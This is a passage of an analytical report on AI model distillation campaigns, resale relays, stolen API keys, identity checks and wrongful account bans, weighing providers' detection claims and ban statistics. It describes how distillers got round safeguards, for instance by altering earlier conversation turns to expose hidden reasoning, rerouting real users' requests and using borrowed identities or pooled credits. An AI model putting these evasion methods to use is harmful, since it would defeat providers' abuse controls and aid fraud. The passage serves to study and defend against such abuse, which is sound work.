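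One relay ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. Khilar's monitors look for a shared interest in one subject, which the unrelated requests would weaken. Khilar did not test the monitors on relays, so their detection rates are a poor guide to how often a provider would find one.

### From a group of accounts to a company's name

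To accuse a company of distillation, a provider has to show that the accounts are linked, that the company is behind them, and that it wants the answers for training. Anthropic had different evidence for each claim, some of it stronger than the rest.

There is good evidence that DeepSeek's accounts belonged together. They sent synchronized traffic, followed identical patterns and shared payment methods. The timing alone could also come from an honest company that spreads its jobs over several keys, but unrelated customers rarely share a payment method.

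Anthropic says that it used metadata to trace DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and to match Moonshot's to senior staff. This would be strong evidence that those people used Claude, but it would not show that they were distilling it, because an engineer at an AI company might use a rival's model to write code or to compare it with the company's own. Anthropic does not sell Claude commercially in China, so such use would still break its rules.

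The evidence of purpose comes mainly from the prompts. DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, which produces the material a distiller wants. They also had Claude grade answers against written criteria, so that its grades could serve as the reward for training another model by trial and error. Companies use models as graders in ordinary testing, so the grading requests are weaker evidence of distillation than the requests for reasoning.

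MiniMax's behaviour is consistent with distillation but doesn't prove it. Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours, though programmers also switch quickly to a better model. The traffic also matched MiniMax's product plans, which is further evidence of distillation because ordinary programmers would have no reason to follow MiniMax's release schedule.

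Anthropic had "high confidence" in all three attributions, but its announcement includes no logs or account records, so outsiders can't repeat the tracing. Anthropic also has a stake in the claims, because it competes with the three companies and argued in the same announcement that distillation strengthens the case for American controls on chip exports, which it has long supported. Its own record on using other people's work is mixed. Fortune (2026) noted that Anthropic paid $1.5 billion in September 2025 to settle claims that it had downloaded about 500,000 books from pirate libraries to train its models.

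Anthropic also has a financial reason not to ban distillers, since those with working payment cards are paying customers. The Tribune reports that Anthropic acknowledged turning away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic. A company could accuse its rivals of invented or exaggerated abuse without giving up that revenue. The bans therefore make it more likely that Anthropic believes its own findings, though it could still be wrong about who was behind some of the accounts.

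OpenAI has made similar accusations. In a memo of 12 February 2026, quoted by TechInformed, it told a committee of the House of Representatives that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American models and hiding its accounts' origins behind third-party services. The memo supports Anthropic's account of how the traffic arrives, but OpenAI also competes with DeepSeek.

### Real people's questions as training data

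By September 2026, the reported numbers were much larger. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), which summarises an article in The Hacker News, describes accusations against seven Chinese laboratories, including Alibaba, Zhipu and Xiaomi. Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba operation that sought Claude's reasoning, about nine times the February total for three companies. The increase may reflect more distillation, a longer period or better detection, but the totals alone aren't enough to tell which.

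The methods in this account are a bigger problem for detection than the numbers. Some companies fed conversations between their own models and users into Claude, and some silently rerouted their customers' requests to it. According to The Tribune, one request for an analysis of surveillance footage, which reached Claude through Moonshot's Kimi models, had links to the Chinese military. Khilar considered relays the hardest case because rerouted requests come from real people with real problems.

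Others bought transcripts of users' conversations from resellers. A distiller that does this doesn't need an account with the provider, so the provider could verify every customer's identity without finding the distiller. The accounts belong to the reseller, and the reseller's customers wrote the prompts.

These cases come from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026 and includes hacking, fraud and surveillance as well as distillation. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. The report is therefore good evidence of what determined abusers can do, but poor evidence of what most abuse looks like or how many ordinary cases there were for each notable one.

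The investigations also start from several places. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources. Finding a campaign through a partner's tip is not evidence that Anthropic's own classifiers would have found it. A provider could help readers judge its detectors by publishing the share of campaigns first found through each source.

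Providers could also use each other's findings to estimate how much they miss. Suppose one provider finds 100 relays, another finds 50, and 25 appear on both lists. The first provider found half of the relays on the second's list, which suggests that it finds about half of all relays, so the total would be about 200. Biologists use this method to count animals. It assumes that the two searches are independent. The estimate would be too low if the same relays were easy for both providers to spot, or if the providers shared indicators, as Anthropic already does. The providers would therefore have to compare lists from before they exchanged information.

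### The American government's advisory

In September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, published a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely" with the Chinese government's awareness. They describe distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy.

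The advisory adds to Anthropic's reports because it covers four American developers' models, while Anthropic could have seen only its own. But it is hard to tell how independent the advisory is, because the agencies probably relied at least partly on information from the same developers. For DeepSeek and Moonshot, the agencies list the models and skills that the companies allegedly copied but don't explain how investigators traced the requests.

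Some details also need correction or explanation. The agencies state that DeepSeek distilled several models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Those models include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, after that period and months after R1's release. DeepSeek did publish later versions of V3, so the agencies may have given the wrong dates. The agencies' list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download and run, so a company doesn't need a fraudulent account to learn from it. The agencies also mention that MiniMax used Claude to write its own software, as many paying customers do.

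These errors are a reason not to treat each item in the advisory as an established fact. They don't refute the main accusation, since the companies could have distilled other models on the lists.

Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists the warning signs the agencies want providers to look for. The table combines them with those in Anthropic's February announcement and gives an example of an innocent customer who might show each sign.

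| Signal | Kind | Innocent customer who might show it |
|---|---|---|
| Several accounts share a payment method | Payment | A firm that pays for its employees' accounts |
| Metadata matches a rival's employees | Identity | An engineer trying out a competitor's product |
| Identifying metadata suddenly changes | Identity and device | A customer who replaces a computer or software |
| Accounts act in a coordinated way | Behaviour | A start-up that spreads tests over ten keys |
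| Use continues day and night without a pause | Behaviour | Almost any company with an automated API service |
| A new subscription reaches its limit at once | Behaviour | A programmer with a deadline |
| The balance of subscription and API use is unusual | Behaviour and billing | A small firm that prefers a flat monthly fee |

Most of these are signals of behaviour, and several detect automation more directly than abuse. Constant use means little on an API, but on a personal subscription it is good evidence that somebody is breaking its terms, because a person has to sleep. Such use does not show that anyone is training a model. The agencies reported that Chinese companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers, which is cheaper than paying for each token.

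The agencies recommend stronger identity checks, closer monitoring and more sharing of information among model developers, clouds and resellers. They also suggest that providers quietly reduce the value of the answers they give suspects, for example by limiting the depth of the reasoning they show, varying its style or moving suspects to a weaker model.

Secrecy makes this effective against a distiller, who may not notice that the training data got worse, but it also removes the best way to correct mistakes. An honest customer whose account is closed will complain, and the provider can look again, but one who unknowingly receives a weaker model has no reason to complain. If that customer is testing models before buying one, it will also get the wrong result. A provider using this method would have to audit a random sample of its suspects to learn how often it is wrong.

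### Protecting the reasoning instead of finding the distiller

Since a detector can't always identify distillers, Anthropic also changed its product to make the most valuable data harder for all customers to extract, as *Preserved thinking* describes. When Claude reasons before answering an API request, the API returns the reasoning in encrypted form. The customer's program sends this encrypted block back with its next message so that Claude can continue from where it stopped. Distillers had found that they could get Claude to reveal the reasoning by altering earlier parts of the conversation.

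The API now returns an error if a block comes back with a conversation other than the one that produced it. On several recent models, only the account that created a block, or a linked account, can use it. A relay that saves its transcripts before a ban therefore can't simply continue the conversations from a new account. This restriction won't affect the start-up with ten keys if its accounts are in one organisation on Anthropic's platform, AWS or Google Cloud, because Anthropic treats those accounts as linked.

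This protection doesn't require judging the customer's intentions, but it also inconveniences honest developers. Many programs shorten long conversations by replacing old messages with a summary, and these programs may need changes. Developers can drop the blocks instead, but Claude may then use many more tokens.

Anthropic first applied the check to API accounts opened on or after 31 August 2026, because it saw the highest concentration of distillation among new accounts. Account age is a useful signal, but honest customers also start with new accounts, and exempting older accounts made them more valuable to distillers. The exemption does not apply to Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2.

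Anthropic estimates in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) that its new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90% to 99%. The Straits Times reports in *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* that the measure is the number of reasoning tokens distillers extract, which is now 10 to 100 times lower.

The estimate leaves out extraction that Anthropic didn't recognise. Suppose distillers took 100 units of reasoning before the change and Anthropic noticed 80. If it notices 4 units now, it reports a fall of 95%. If the 20 units it never noticed continue as before, the true total is 24 and the fall is 76%. The real error may be smaller, because the check on encrypted reasoning also stops distillers whom Anthropic hasn't noticed. The estimate doesn't cover distillers who settle for Claude's final answers or move to another company's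 model.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a similar combination of classifiers, API restrictions and investigations of coordinated accounts. In an internal test, automated attackers tried to recover reasoning a model had produced for an earlier prompt. They succeeded in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and in 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. This comparison has an advantage over Anthropic's estimate because the testers know about every attempt, including the successful ones. But it measures how well the safeguards resist OpenAI's own attackers, and real distillers may use other methods.

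### What a 0.1% error rate means

Anthropic also reports a false-positive rate below 0.1%. According to the Tribune, the figure applies to a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning, so it most likely means that the classifier wrongly blocks fewer than one in 1,000 innocent requests. It does not measure how many banned accounts were innocent, or show that fewer than one in 1,000 honest customers ever gets flagged.

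The difference is large for busy customers. If each request had an independent 0.1% chance of being wrongly blocked, a customer who sent 1,000 requests would have a 63% chance of at least one false block (1 − 0.999^1,000). A start-up that sent 20,000 test requests a night would lose about 20 of them. In practice, mistakes probably cluster among customers whose work resembles extraction, such as researchers who study how models reason.

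KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that since 24 September, Anthropic has charged for some requests that it blocks before Claude answers, if it estimates that the filter's error rate is below 0.1%. If a provider charges the full price for blocked requests and blocks 90% of a distiller's requests, each answer costs the distiller ten times as much. An honest customer who loses 0.1% of requests pays about 0.1% more per answer. The charge therefore raises costs far more for distillers than for most honest customers, without the provider having to identify anyone. However, the few honest customers with many false blocks also pay more, and the charge doesn't deter someone who pays with a stolen card.

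Anthropic's published measure for bans is speed. KultureGeek reports that the company has banned tens of thousands of accounts connected with distillation, sometimes less than two hours after an operation began, by combining signals from wording, payment methods and timing across accounts. The speed of the bans doesn't show whether the behavioural signals (wording and timing) or the payment signals contributed more to detection.

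Two hours is fast enough to make many accounts unprofitable, but not all. An account that sent ten requests a minute would collect 1,200 answers in that time, more than the average account in the February campaigns. The figure also covers only the quickest of the campaigns that Anthropic caught, so it excludes any relay that is still running unnoticed. A provider could give a better picture by publishing the typical delay for all the campaigns it found and the number of answers each had already collected.

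The accused companies could in principle challenge the figures, since they know what they did. Z.AI did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the October accusations.

### Stolen keys and hijacked accounts

According to ClawBeat, the distillation campaigns in Anthropic's September report relied on stolen credit cards and illegally obtained API keys as well as fraudulent accounts. A stolen card may be attached to an account in a false name, and a careful check at sign-up could discover the mismatch. A stolen key belongs to a genuine account whose name, address and payment record are all correct, so verifying the customer doesn't reveal that somebody else is using the service.

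Microsoft encountered this in 2024. In July it noticed that someone was using some customers' Azure OpenAI API keys to produce content that broke its rules, and its investigation found that the keys had been stolen. Microsoft detected the misuse from the content, while the identity records pointed to the victims. That December it filed a lawsuit in a federal court in Virginia, alleging that a group had used the stolen keys to get into the service and had sold access to others. In February 2025, it named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Because Microsoft made these claims in court, it had to set out far more of its evidence than Anthropic did in its announcements, and the defendants had a formal way to answer.

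A provider can compare a hijacked account's activity with its own history, which a new account lacks. If a dental practice has sent 200 requests a day from the same office for a year and suddenly sends 50,000 from another country, the provider can spot the change without a model of what distillers look like. The change of location and software is one of the warning signs in the government's advisory, and the jump in volume is another reason to look. The practice may instead have launched a new product on a new server, but the provider can ask, and a real customer whose key has leaked will usually want to know.

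An account's history is less useful for detecting theft when the thief makes few requests. A thief who adds 20 requests a day to the practice's 200 stays within its normal variation, but could still collect many answers by doing the same with several thousand keys. The victims could detect this more easily than the provider because they know which of their programs should be running, but they would have to check the usage on their bills.

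## Identity checks at AI companies and the market for resold access

When an account looks suspicious, a provider can ask its holder for a passport before deciding whether to close it. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both ask some customers for identity documents and reserve some capabilities for customers they have vetted. Resellers known as relays sell access to these companies' models to people who have shown no documents. Studies of these sellers are the best public evidence of how well the checks work, although much of it comes from the sellers' own advertisements.

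### Phone numbers, passports and owners

*How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes Anthropic's basic sign-up checks, which require a phone number, a credit card and a matching billing address. Anthropic's listed reasons for banning users include opening an account from an unsupported location, such as China. The sign-up checks show the country of a card or phone number, which may not be the user's country.

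In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company Persona collects and stores the images, and Anthropic can view them on Persona's systems, for instance to review an appeal. The ID must be a physical document, not a photocopy, screenshot or digital ID. Anyone verifying an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number.

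Anthropic has described the trigger for its identity checks in more than one way. In April a spokesperson said that the checks applied to a small number of cases with signs of fraud or abuse, according to Business Today (2026). Anthropic's help page also mentions access to certain capabilities and routine checks, so a request for a passport doesn't always mean that Anthropic suspects the user of fraud or abuse. Techzine reports that the privacy policy behind the checks, in effect since 8 July, covers individual plans but not business subscriptions.

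Asking for documents only after a warning sign can make a rough detector more usable. In an earlier example, a detector flagged 450 abusive accounts and 1,000 innocent ones. If the provider banned them all, 69% of the bans would be mistakes. Suppose it instead asks all 1,450 for identification and bans those who don't supply it. If 300 of the abusers and 50 of the innocent customers fail, 14% of the bans are mistakes. But the other 150 abusers pass, and they do more damage if the provider now trusts them.

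A passport also doesn't show who owns the customer's employer. Since 5 September 2025, Anthropic has barred companies anywhere in the world if firms headquartered in unsupported regions, such as China, own more than half of them, directly or indirectly. Qian explains that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms had previously kept their access. The documents Anthropic requests from organisations don't include a list of owners. Anthropic could look up a company's registration number, but the registered shareholder may be another company with owners of its own.

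Nationality was even harder to verify. On 12 June 2026, the American government put export controls on Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which required the company to block access for foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after the government had lifted the controls. Anthropic had been checking passports for two months by then, but only for selected accounts, so the checks could not enforce a rule that applied to every user.

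OpenAI ties its checks more closely to particular features. It introduced them for organisations in April 2025 as a condition for using advanced models through its API, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* now distinguishes business verification, which may involve registration and tax records, from identity verification, which requires a physical ID and sometimes a selfie. Depending on the product, customers need one or both.

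OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation, and may block those who try to verify more. An operator who wants forty verified accounts therefore needs forty people. A customer who fails the check keeps the access they already had, so a mistaken refusal harms an honest customer less than a ban would, but an abuser who fails also keeps their basic account.

### Stronger capabilities for verified customers

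Under tiered access, a provider gives customers more capability once they have proved who they are. Providers use it mainly for computer security, where a company testing its own software may send the same request as someone planning to break into it.

Anthropic screens requests with classifiers that block dangerous uses. It deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic first released it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work.

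Suppose 10,000 people ask a model to show how to exploit a weakness in a program, and 100 of them mean harm. If the provider refuses everyone, it turns away 9,900 honest people, and if it helps everyone, it assists 100 attackers. If it helps only 2,000 security professionals it has vetted, one of whom is malicious, it assists 1,999 honest people and one attacker.

OpenAI runs a similar programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. It launched the programme in February 2026 and added tiers in April, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. In June the programme had three levels.

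| Access | What OpenAI changes | Intended work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Standard safeguards | Reviewing and repairing code |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | More precise safeguards for verified defenders | Analysing malware, confirming reported weaknesses |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | A specialised model, with stronger verification and account controls | Authorised attacks on test systems |

OpenAI has since introduced tiers called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Applicants may have to describe their organisation and the work they want to do, and a commercial contract does not guarantee approval. Members may not resell the access or use it in products for outside customers. OpenAI also tells them to keep this work in a separate workspace. That should make misuse easier to spot, because a workspace for one company's security team would not normally carry requests from hundreds of unrelated people.

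A passport shows the provider who an applicant is, but not whether the owner of a particular system has agreed to a test. Tiered access also makes verified accounts worth more to a thief or reseller, so a check that makes stealing or reselling ordinary accounts unprofitable may be too weak for these. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that since 1 September, individual members have had to log in with a passkey stored on a physical device. This stops a thief who has only a stolen password, but not a member who chooses to pass on other people's requests.

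### Claude at a tenth of the list price

Qian, a research associate at the Oxford China Policy Lab, published her study of Chinese relays in the newsletter ChinaTalk in May 2026. She used public discussions among developers, community lists that rank relays by price and reliability, informal conversations and desk research. She doesn't report how many people she spoke to or how many relays she examined, so her study is better evidence of how the market works than of its size.

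Most participants handle only one or two steps and never meet the others. Some sell bulk accounts, phone verification or payment cards. Relay operators buy from them, run the service and collect payment through WeChat or Alipay. Their customers include programmers, firms and smaller resellers, who sell access to individuals on shopping sites such as Taobao. If Anthropic closes a relay's accounts, the suppliers and customers remain, and Qian reports that a replacement can be running within hours.

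Relays usually charge 1 yuan for tokens that Anthropic sells for $1. At seven yuan to the dollar, that is a discount of about 86%, and Qian gives a range of 70% to 90%. Operators keep prices low partly by using free credits, discounts meant for companies or universities, and flat-fee subscriptions shared by several people. Some accounts may use stolen cards. Operators can save more by secretly substituting a cheaper model, or earn more by selling their customers' conversations. Several developers said publicly that the conversations were the real source of profit, but Qian could not establish whether relays systematically sell them.

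Her most important claim about identity checks is that agents travel to poorer countries in Africa and Latin America to recruit people who will pass the checks in person. Even a correctly working system that compares a live face with a genuine passport would then let the relay in.

The evidence for this claim is thin. Qian attributes it to informal conversations and desk research, and doesn't give the number of recruits or a documented case at Anthropic. The only price she gives is for iris scans from Worldcoin, a project that uses them to identify people. Traders sold scans of people in Cambodia and Kenya for under $30. This precedent makes the claim plausible, but it doesn't show how many of Anthropic's verified accounts belong to recruited people.

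DomainTools' *SecuritySnack* surveyed websites claiming to sell accounts that have already passed identity checks, including accounts for rented servers. These advertisements are evidence that sellers expect demand, but they don't show that the accounts work. Qian also mentions that she still uses Claude in mainland China through a connection in Singapore and has not triggered an identity check. This is a single case, but it fits Anthropic's statements that the company checks only some users.

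### Small sellers and free credits

In August 2026, Okta, which sells login and sign-up software, published a study of similar sellers outside the Chinese-language market. Okta found more than half a dozen advertisements on underground forums and messaging services, and looked closely at two of the advertised services.

One of them, Poison Claude, charged 5% to 15% of the list price and accepted cryptocurrency. Its operators openly explained that they pooled accounts with free credits, such as the $100 that AWS gave new customers. They also mistakenly left a status page public, which showed 881 users, 872 of them active. The other service, Ecomagent, said it used start-up credits, and its status page showed fewer than 1,000 users.

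These are among the few user counts available for any relay, but they come from the sellers' own servers. Few online services have 99% of their registered users active at any time, so "active" at Poison Claude may mean only that the account was still open. Ecomagent's description of its supply is also uncertain, because a sample answer on its website carried a marker from Google's cloud but Okta's test of the service did not return one.

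The prices give a rough idea of how much a check would have to cost such sellers to stop them. An operator who resells a $100 credit at 5% to 15% of the list price receives $5 to $15. A phone check at the average American price of $0.26 barely reduces this, while having to pay $30 for a borrowed identity would make the account lose money. But Google offers start-ups up to $350,000 in credits, which would bring in $17,500 to $52,500 at the same rates, enough to pay for very convincing paperwork. A provider could reduce this abuse by releasing large credits gradually as a start-up builds up a record of normal use.

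Okta also contacted sellers directly. One sold it an account with an AI video service for $40 and falsely promised that the account would become a paid membership after the free trial. The seller had a history of defrauding customers. Researchers who rely on advertisements may therefore overestimate how many working accounts are for sale. They may also miss the most careful operators, because a relay that supplies one large laboratory does not need to advertise.

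Okta reported the services to Cloudflare, Anthropic, AWS and Google. Cloudflare put a warning in front of Poison Claude's website, but by 16 July it had declined to act against a second address that the service used.

### Who buys from relays

Academic papers provide good evidence that many customers of relays are not criminals. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched the code that researchers publish with their work. Among papers from two leading AI conferences in 2024, they found 92 projects that called a language model over the internet, and 21 of these used at least one relay. They then looked for the same relays in other published code and identified 17 relays used in 187 papers, 116 of them accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. Most of the papers' authors worked in places, such as China, where the makers of some leading models do not sell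 access to them.

These customers published the evidence under their own names, which people with something to hide rarely do. The method can't show what share of relay customers are researchers, because it misses everyone who doesn't publish code. But the evidence supports Qian's description of customers as professors, students, programmers and hobbyists who want a cheaper service or one they can't otherwise get. They may be breaking the model developer's rules, but they are using the model for ordinary work.

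Zhang and colleagues found that anonymous individuals ran 15 of the 17 relays. Four of the relays had closed by the time the paper appeared. The researchers tested three relays in depth, although Qian describes the study as an audit of all 17. They compared the answers with known patterns of different models, and 11 of the 24 combinations of relay and model failed. In four of these, the closest match was a larger or newer model than the one ordered. An operator cutting costs would have little reason to make that substitution, so some failures may come from careless routing or errors in the test.

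In a more recent study, *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested 20 relays that sold newer models, either GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. They chose questions that the genuine models usually answer correctly and cheaper models often get wrong. Seven of the ten cheap relays and two of the ten others gave answers noticeably different from the official service's. If price made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear by chance about 7% of the time. The sample included only relays with English websites that accepted cards or PayPal, so it probably left out most of the relays in Qian's study.

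Advertised discounts can also be misleading. For identical requests, five relays reported 4,200 to 60,000 more input tokens than the official service. Wu and colleagues could check the account balance at one of these relays, and found that the relay charged for the extra tokens. A customer who sent 5,000 tokens at a tenth of the official price, but was charged for 60,000 more, would pay 30% more than the official service charges.

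A relay's user count is an upper limit on the number of people who reach the advertised model through it, because the relay may send some customers to a cheaper model. Those customers never appear in the logs of the company whose model they think they are using.

### The account holder and the user

An identity check identifies the account holder, who may not be the person writing the prompts, even when the account belongs to a lawful business. Gateways such as OpenRouter give programmers access to many companies' models through one service. OpenRouter reports more than 200 trillion tokens a month and 10 million users, according to *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026). Sun and colleagues tested five open-source gateway programs and found that, by default, none gave each customer a separate credential with the model's maker.

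| Arrangement | Whom the provider can identify | Who writes the prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Direct purchase | The customer | The customer or its staff |
| Lawful gateway | The gateway company | The gateway's customers |
| Relay with borrowed identities | The people who lent their names | The relay's customers |
| Stolen account | The victim | The thief, or whoever bought the access |

In every row, the provider could have a genuine document from a real person or company. A stricter check would help only with relays, and only if it made borrowed identities harder to get. For stolen accounts, the provider needs better login security. The lawful gateway needs no new identity check, but the provider could require it to pass on a label for each customer. Sun and colleagues recommend such labels to keep customers' data apart. A provider could also use them to block one abusive customer without cutting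 off the gateway's other customers. A relay that hides its resale would have no reason to supply these labels.

Qian argues that a terrorist could use the same route as a developer in China, and that American companies don't control the running of the model when requests go through a relay. The first point is sound, but the second is overstated. If the relay really passes a prompt to Claude, Anthropic still runs the model and can block a dangerous request. But it can no longer trace the request to a person, notice that the same person has tried before, or keep that person out by closing an account.

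Closing a relay's accounts can also affect several kinds of user. The same forty accounts might serve a student in Shanghai, a programmer who wants a discount and a company that is distilling the model, so the closure doesn't show that all of them had harmful aims.

### Whether checks raise the price of abuse

Supporters of identity checks can reply that a check needn't stop every abuser if it makes abuse more expensive and leaves evidence. The price differences between countries that University of Cambridge researchers published in the peer-reviewed journal *Science* are good support for the claim about expense for phone checks, but not for passport checks. Advertised prices also understate the cost because some codes fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, codes from one large seller worked 21% of the time and those from another over 90%. At the average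 American price, each working account would cost about $1.24 from the first seller and $0.29 from the second.

Demand also affects prices. In the month before national elections, the price of a fake account rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp. Relays might similarly push up the price if they needed many more identities.

Low relay prices show that Anthropic's checks had not made access expensive by mid-2026, but we can't infer from them what the checks cost operators. An operator who pays with stolen cards or substitutes a cheaper model can charge very little even if identities are expensive. A relay also spreads the cost of each identity over many customers. If Poison Claude bought 50 verified accounts at $30 each, it would spend $1,500, or about $1.70 for each of its 881 users. A better test would be to compare prices at the same relays before and after April 2026,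 and to count how many stayed open.

An identity check also leaves less useful evidence when the identity is borrowed, because it may lead investigators to somebody who sold a face scan and has never heard of the relay. The provider can still reject the same face or document next time, which forces the operator to find a new person. Okta learned about the operators from their mistakes, such as the open status page and a server address that revealed the hosting company, and not from identity records.

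Stricter checks may also harm people who are not customers. Qian warns that traders can reuse a recruited person's face and documents to open fraudulent bank accounts, and that the person may then face the legal consequences. Stricter checks make identities more valuable, which gives traders more reason to recruit people, who are often poor.

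## Lawful customers who are flagged or shut out

Customers who have broken no rule can also lose their accounts. The evidence comes from companies' published ban figures, user complaints, and a few public disputes. The ban figures don't show how many bans were mistakes. The complaints describe how a ban affects a person, but they can't show how common the problem is, because people rarely post about a check that went smoothly.

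### Bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That was almost eight times as many as in the previous half-year. The table's earlier rows come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and the August 2025 and January 2026 editions of *System Trust and Reporting*.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Appeals per 100 bans | Successful appeals |
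|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | about 1,000 | 5.1 | about 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% |

The 10.6% reversal rate covers only bans that were appealed, and more than 96% were not, so it is not the error rate for all bans. An operator with thousands of accounts has little reason to appeal, but some honest people also give up or never learn that they can. If the 42,000 reversed bans were the only mistakes, the error rate would be 0.37%. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, there would have been about 1.2 million mistakes. If one in five wrongly banned people appealed and Anthropic recognised half of those mistakes, there would have been 420,000, or 3.7% of bans.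 The published figures are consistent with all three estimates.

An exact count of mistaken bans would give the precision of the bans, meaning the share that were correct. Anthropic would also have to publish how many honest accounts it has before anyone could calculate the false-positive rate, which is the share of honest accounts that are banned. The figures also count accounts, not people. One relay ran more than 20,000 accounts, so the share of mistakes may be much higher among banned people than among banned accounts.

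It is unclear why the share of successful appeals tripled in 2026. Anthropic may have made more mistakes, or reviewed appeals more carefully or more generously. The periods may also not be strictly comparable, because Anthropic linked the bans to its usage policy in the 2025 editions but also mentioned its terms of service and its rules on supported regions in both 2026 editions.

European law requires some further reporting, but it doesn't fill the gap. OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions, according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, so its suspension totals don't show how many people lost access. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only some features of its chat service.

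Reversal rates vary widely with the business and with who reviews the decision. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, found that very large online platforms reversed 39.1% of the 45.3 million complaints they decided in the second half of 2025. The rate was 9.6% at YouTube and 93.5% at the clothing seller SHEIN. Independent bodies decided only 7,770 disputes in that period, but ruled against the platform in 85.5% of them. This rate may be high partly because users who go that far have unusually strong cases, and partly because evidence is missing. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) notes that platforms fail to supply the content it needs in the vast majority of account suspension cases. These figures mostly concern posts and products, so they are weak evidence of how often AI companies are wrong.

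### Suspended after showing a passport

In October 2026, several people complained that Anthropic had suspended their accounts immediately after they uploaded Russian passports. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes a Russian citizen living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Anthropic offers Claude. He used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and Anthropic had charged him for his subscription two days before it blocked him.

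Users in Georgia and Armenia described similar experiences. One published a letter in which Anthropic's security team told him that its systems had detected "a large number of signals" of policy violations and that staff had confirmed the finding. Anthropic didn't tell him which rule he had broken.

Anthropic had not commented on the complaints when Meduza published its article on 29 October. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) reported the next day that nobody had independently verified that nationality alone caused the suspensions. Anthropic's published policy restricts where people can use Claude and doesn't mention citizenship.

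The timing is the main evidence that the passports mattered. But according to UA.News' *Claude began requiring passports from users in Russia and blocking their accounts*, some people passed the check with Russian driving licences, and Meduza found that some holders of Chinese passports passed too. These cases are evidence against a simple ban by nationality.

The lawyer Yuri Brisov offers another explanation in Kommersant's *Нейросеть ввела паспортный контроль* (2026). He believes Russians are indirect victims of a campaign against disguised connections and unofficial payment services, which people in Russia need to use Claude. Anthropic often asks for documents only after seeing something suspicious, so people who upload a passport are already an unusual group. This explanation fits users inside Russia better than the subscriber in New Zealand. Anthropic may also take a passport as a sign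 of where someone lives if they have no residence permit elsewhere.

Anthropic could test these explanations by using its own records to compare people whose accounts had shown the same warning signs. If it banned 60% of those who then presented a Russian passport and 20% of those who presented another country's passport, the passport would probably have affected the decision.

The appeals also had mixed results. mosregtoday.ru's *Забанили после загранпаспорта* describes a man who used Claude from Russia and lost his account after the passport check. Anthropic restored it about three hours after he appealed, without explaining the ban. It refunded $78.97 for the rest of his subscription, and he then paid $100 to subscribe again. The Insider's *Пользователи чат-бота Claude сообщили о блокировках своих аккаунтов после верификации* reports that another man, apparently also in Russia, appealed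 without success. Anthropic doesn't support Claude in Russia, so a reversed ban doesn't always mean that the customer had kept to the rules.

Bank customers have had similar problems. Bondarenko (2025) wrote in an opinion article that the financial company Revolut had begun blocking the accounts of Russian and Belarusian nationals living in the European Union, including those with humanitarian visas.

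### The hidden time-zone check

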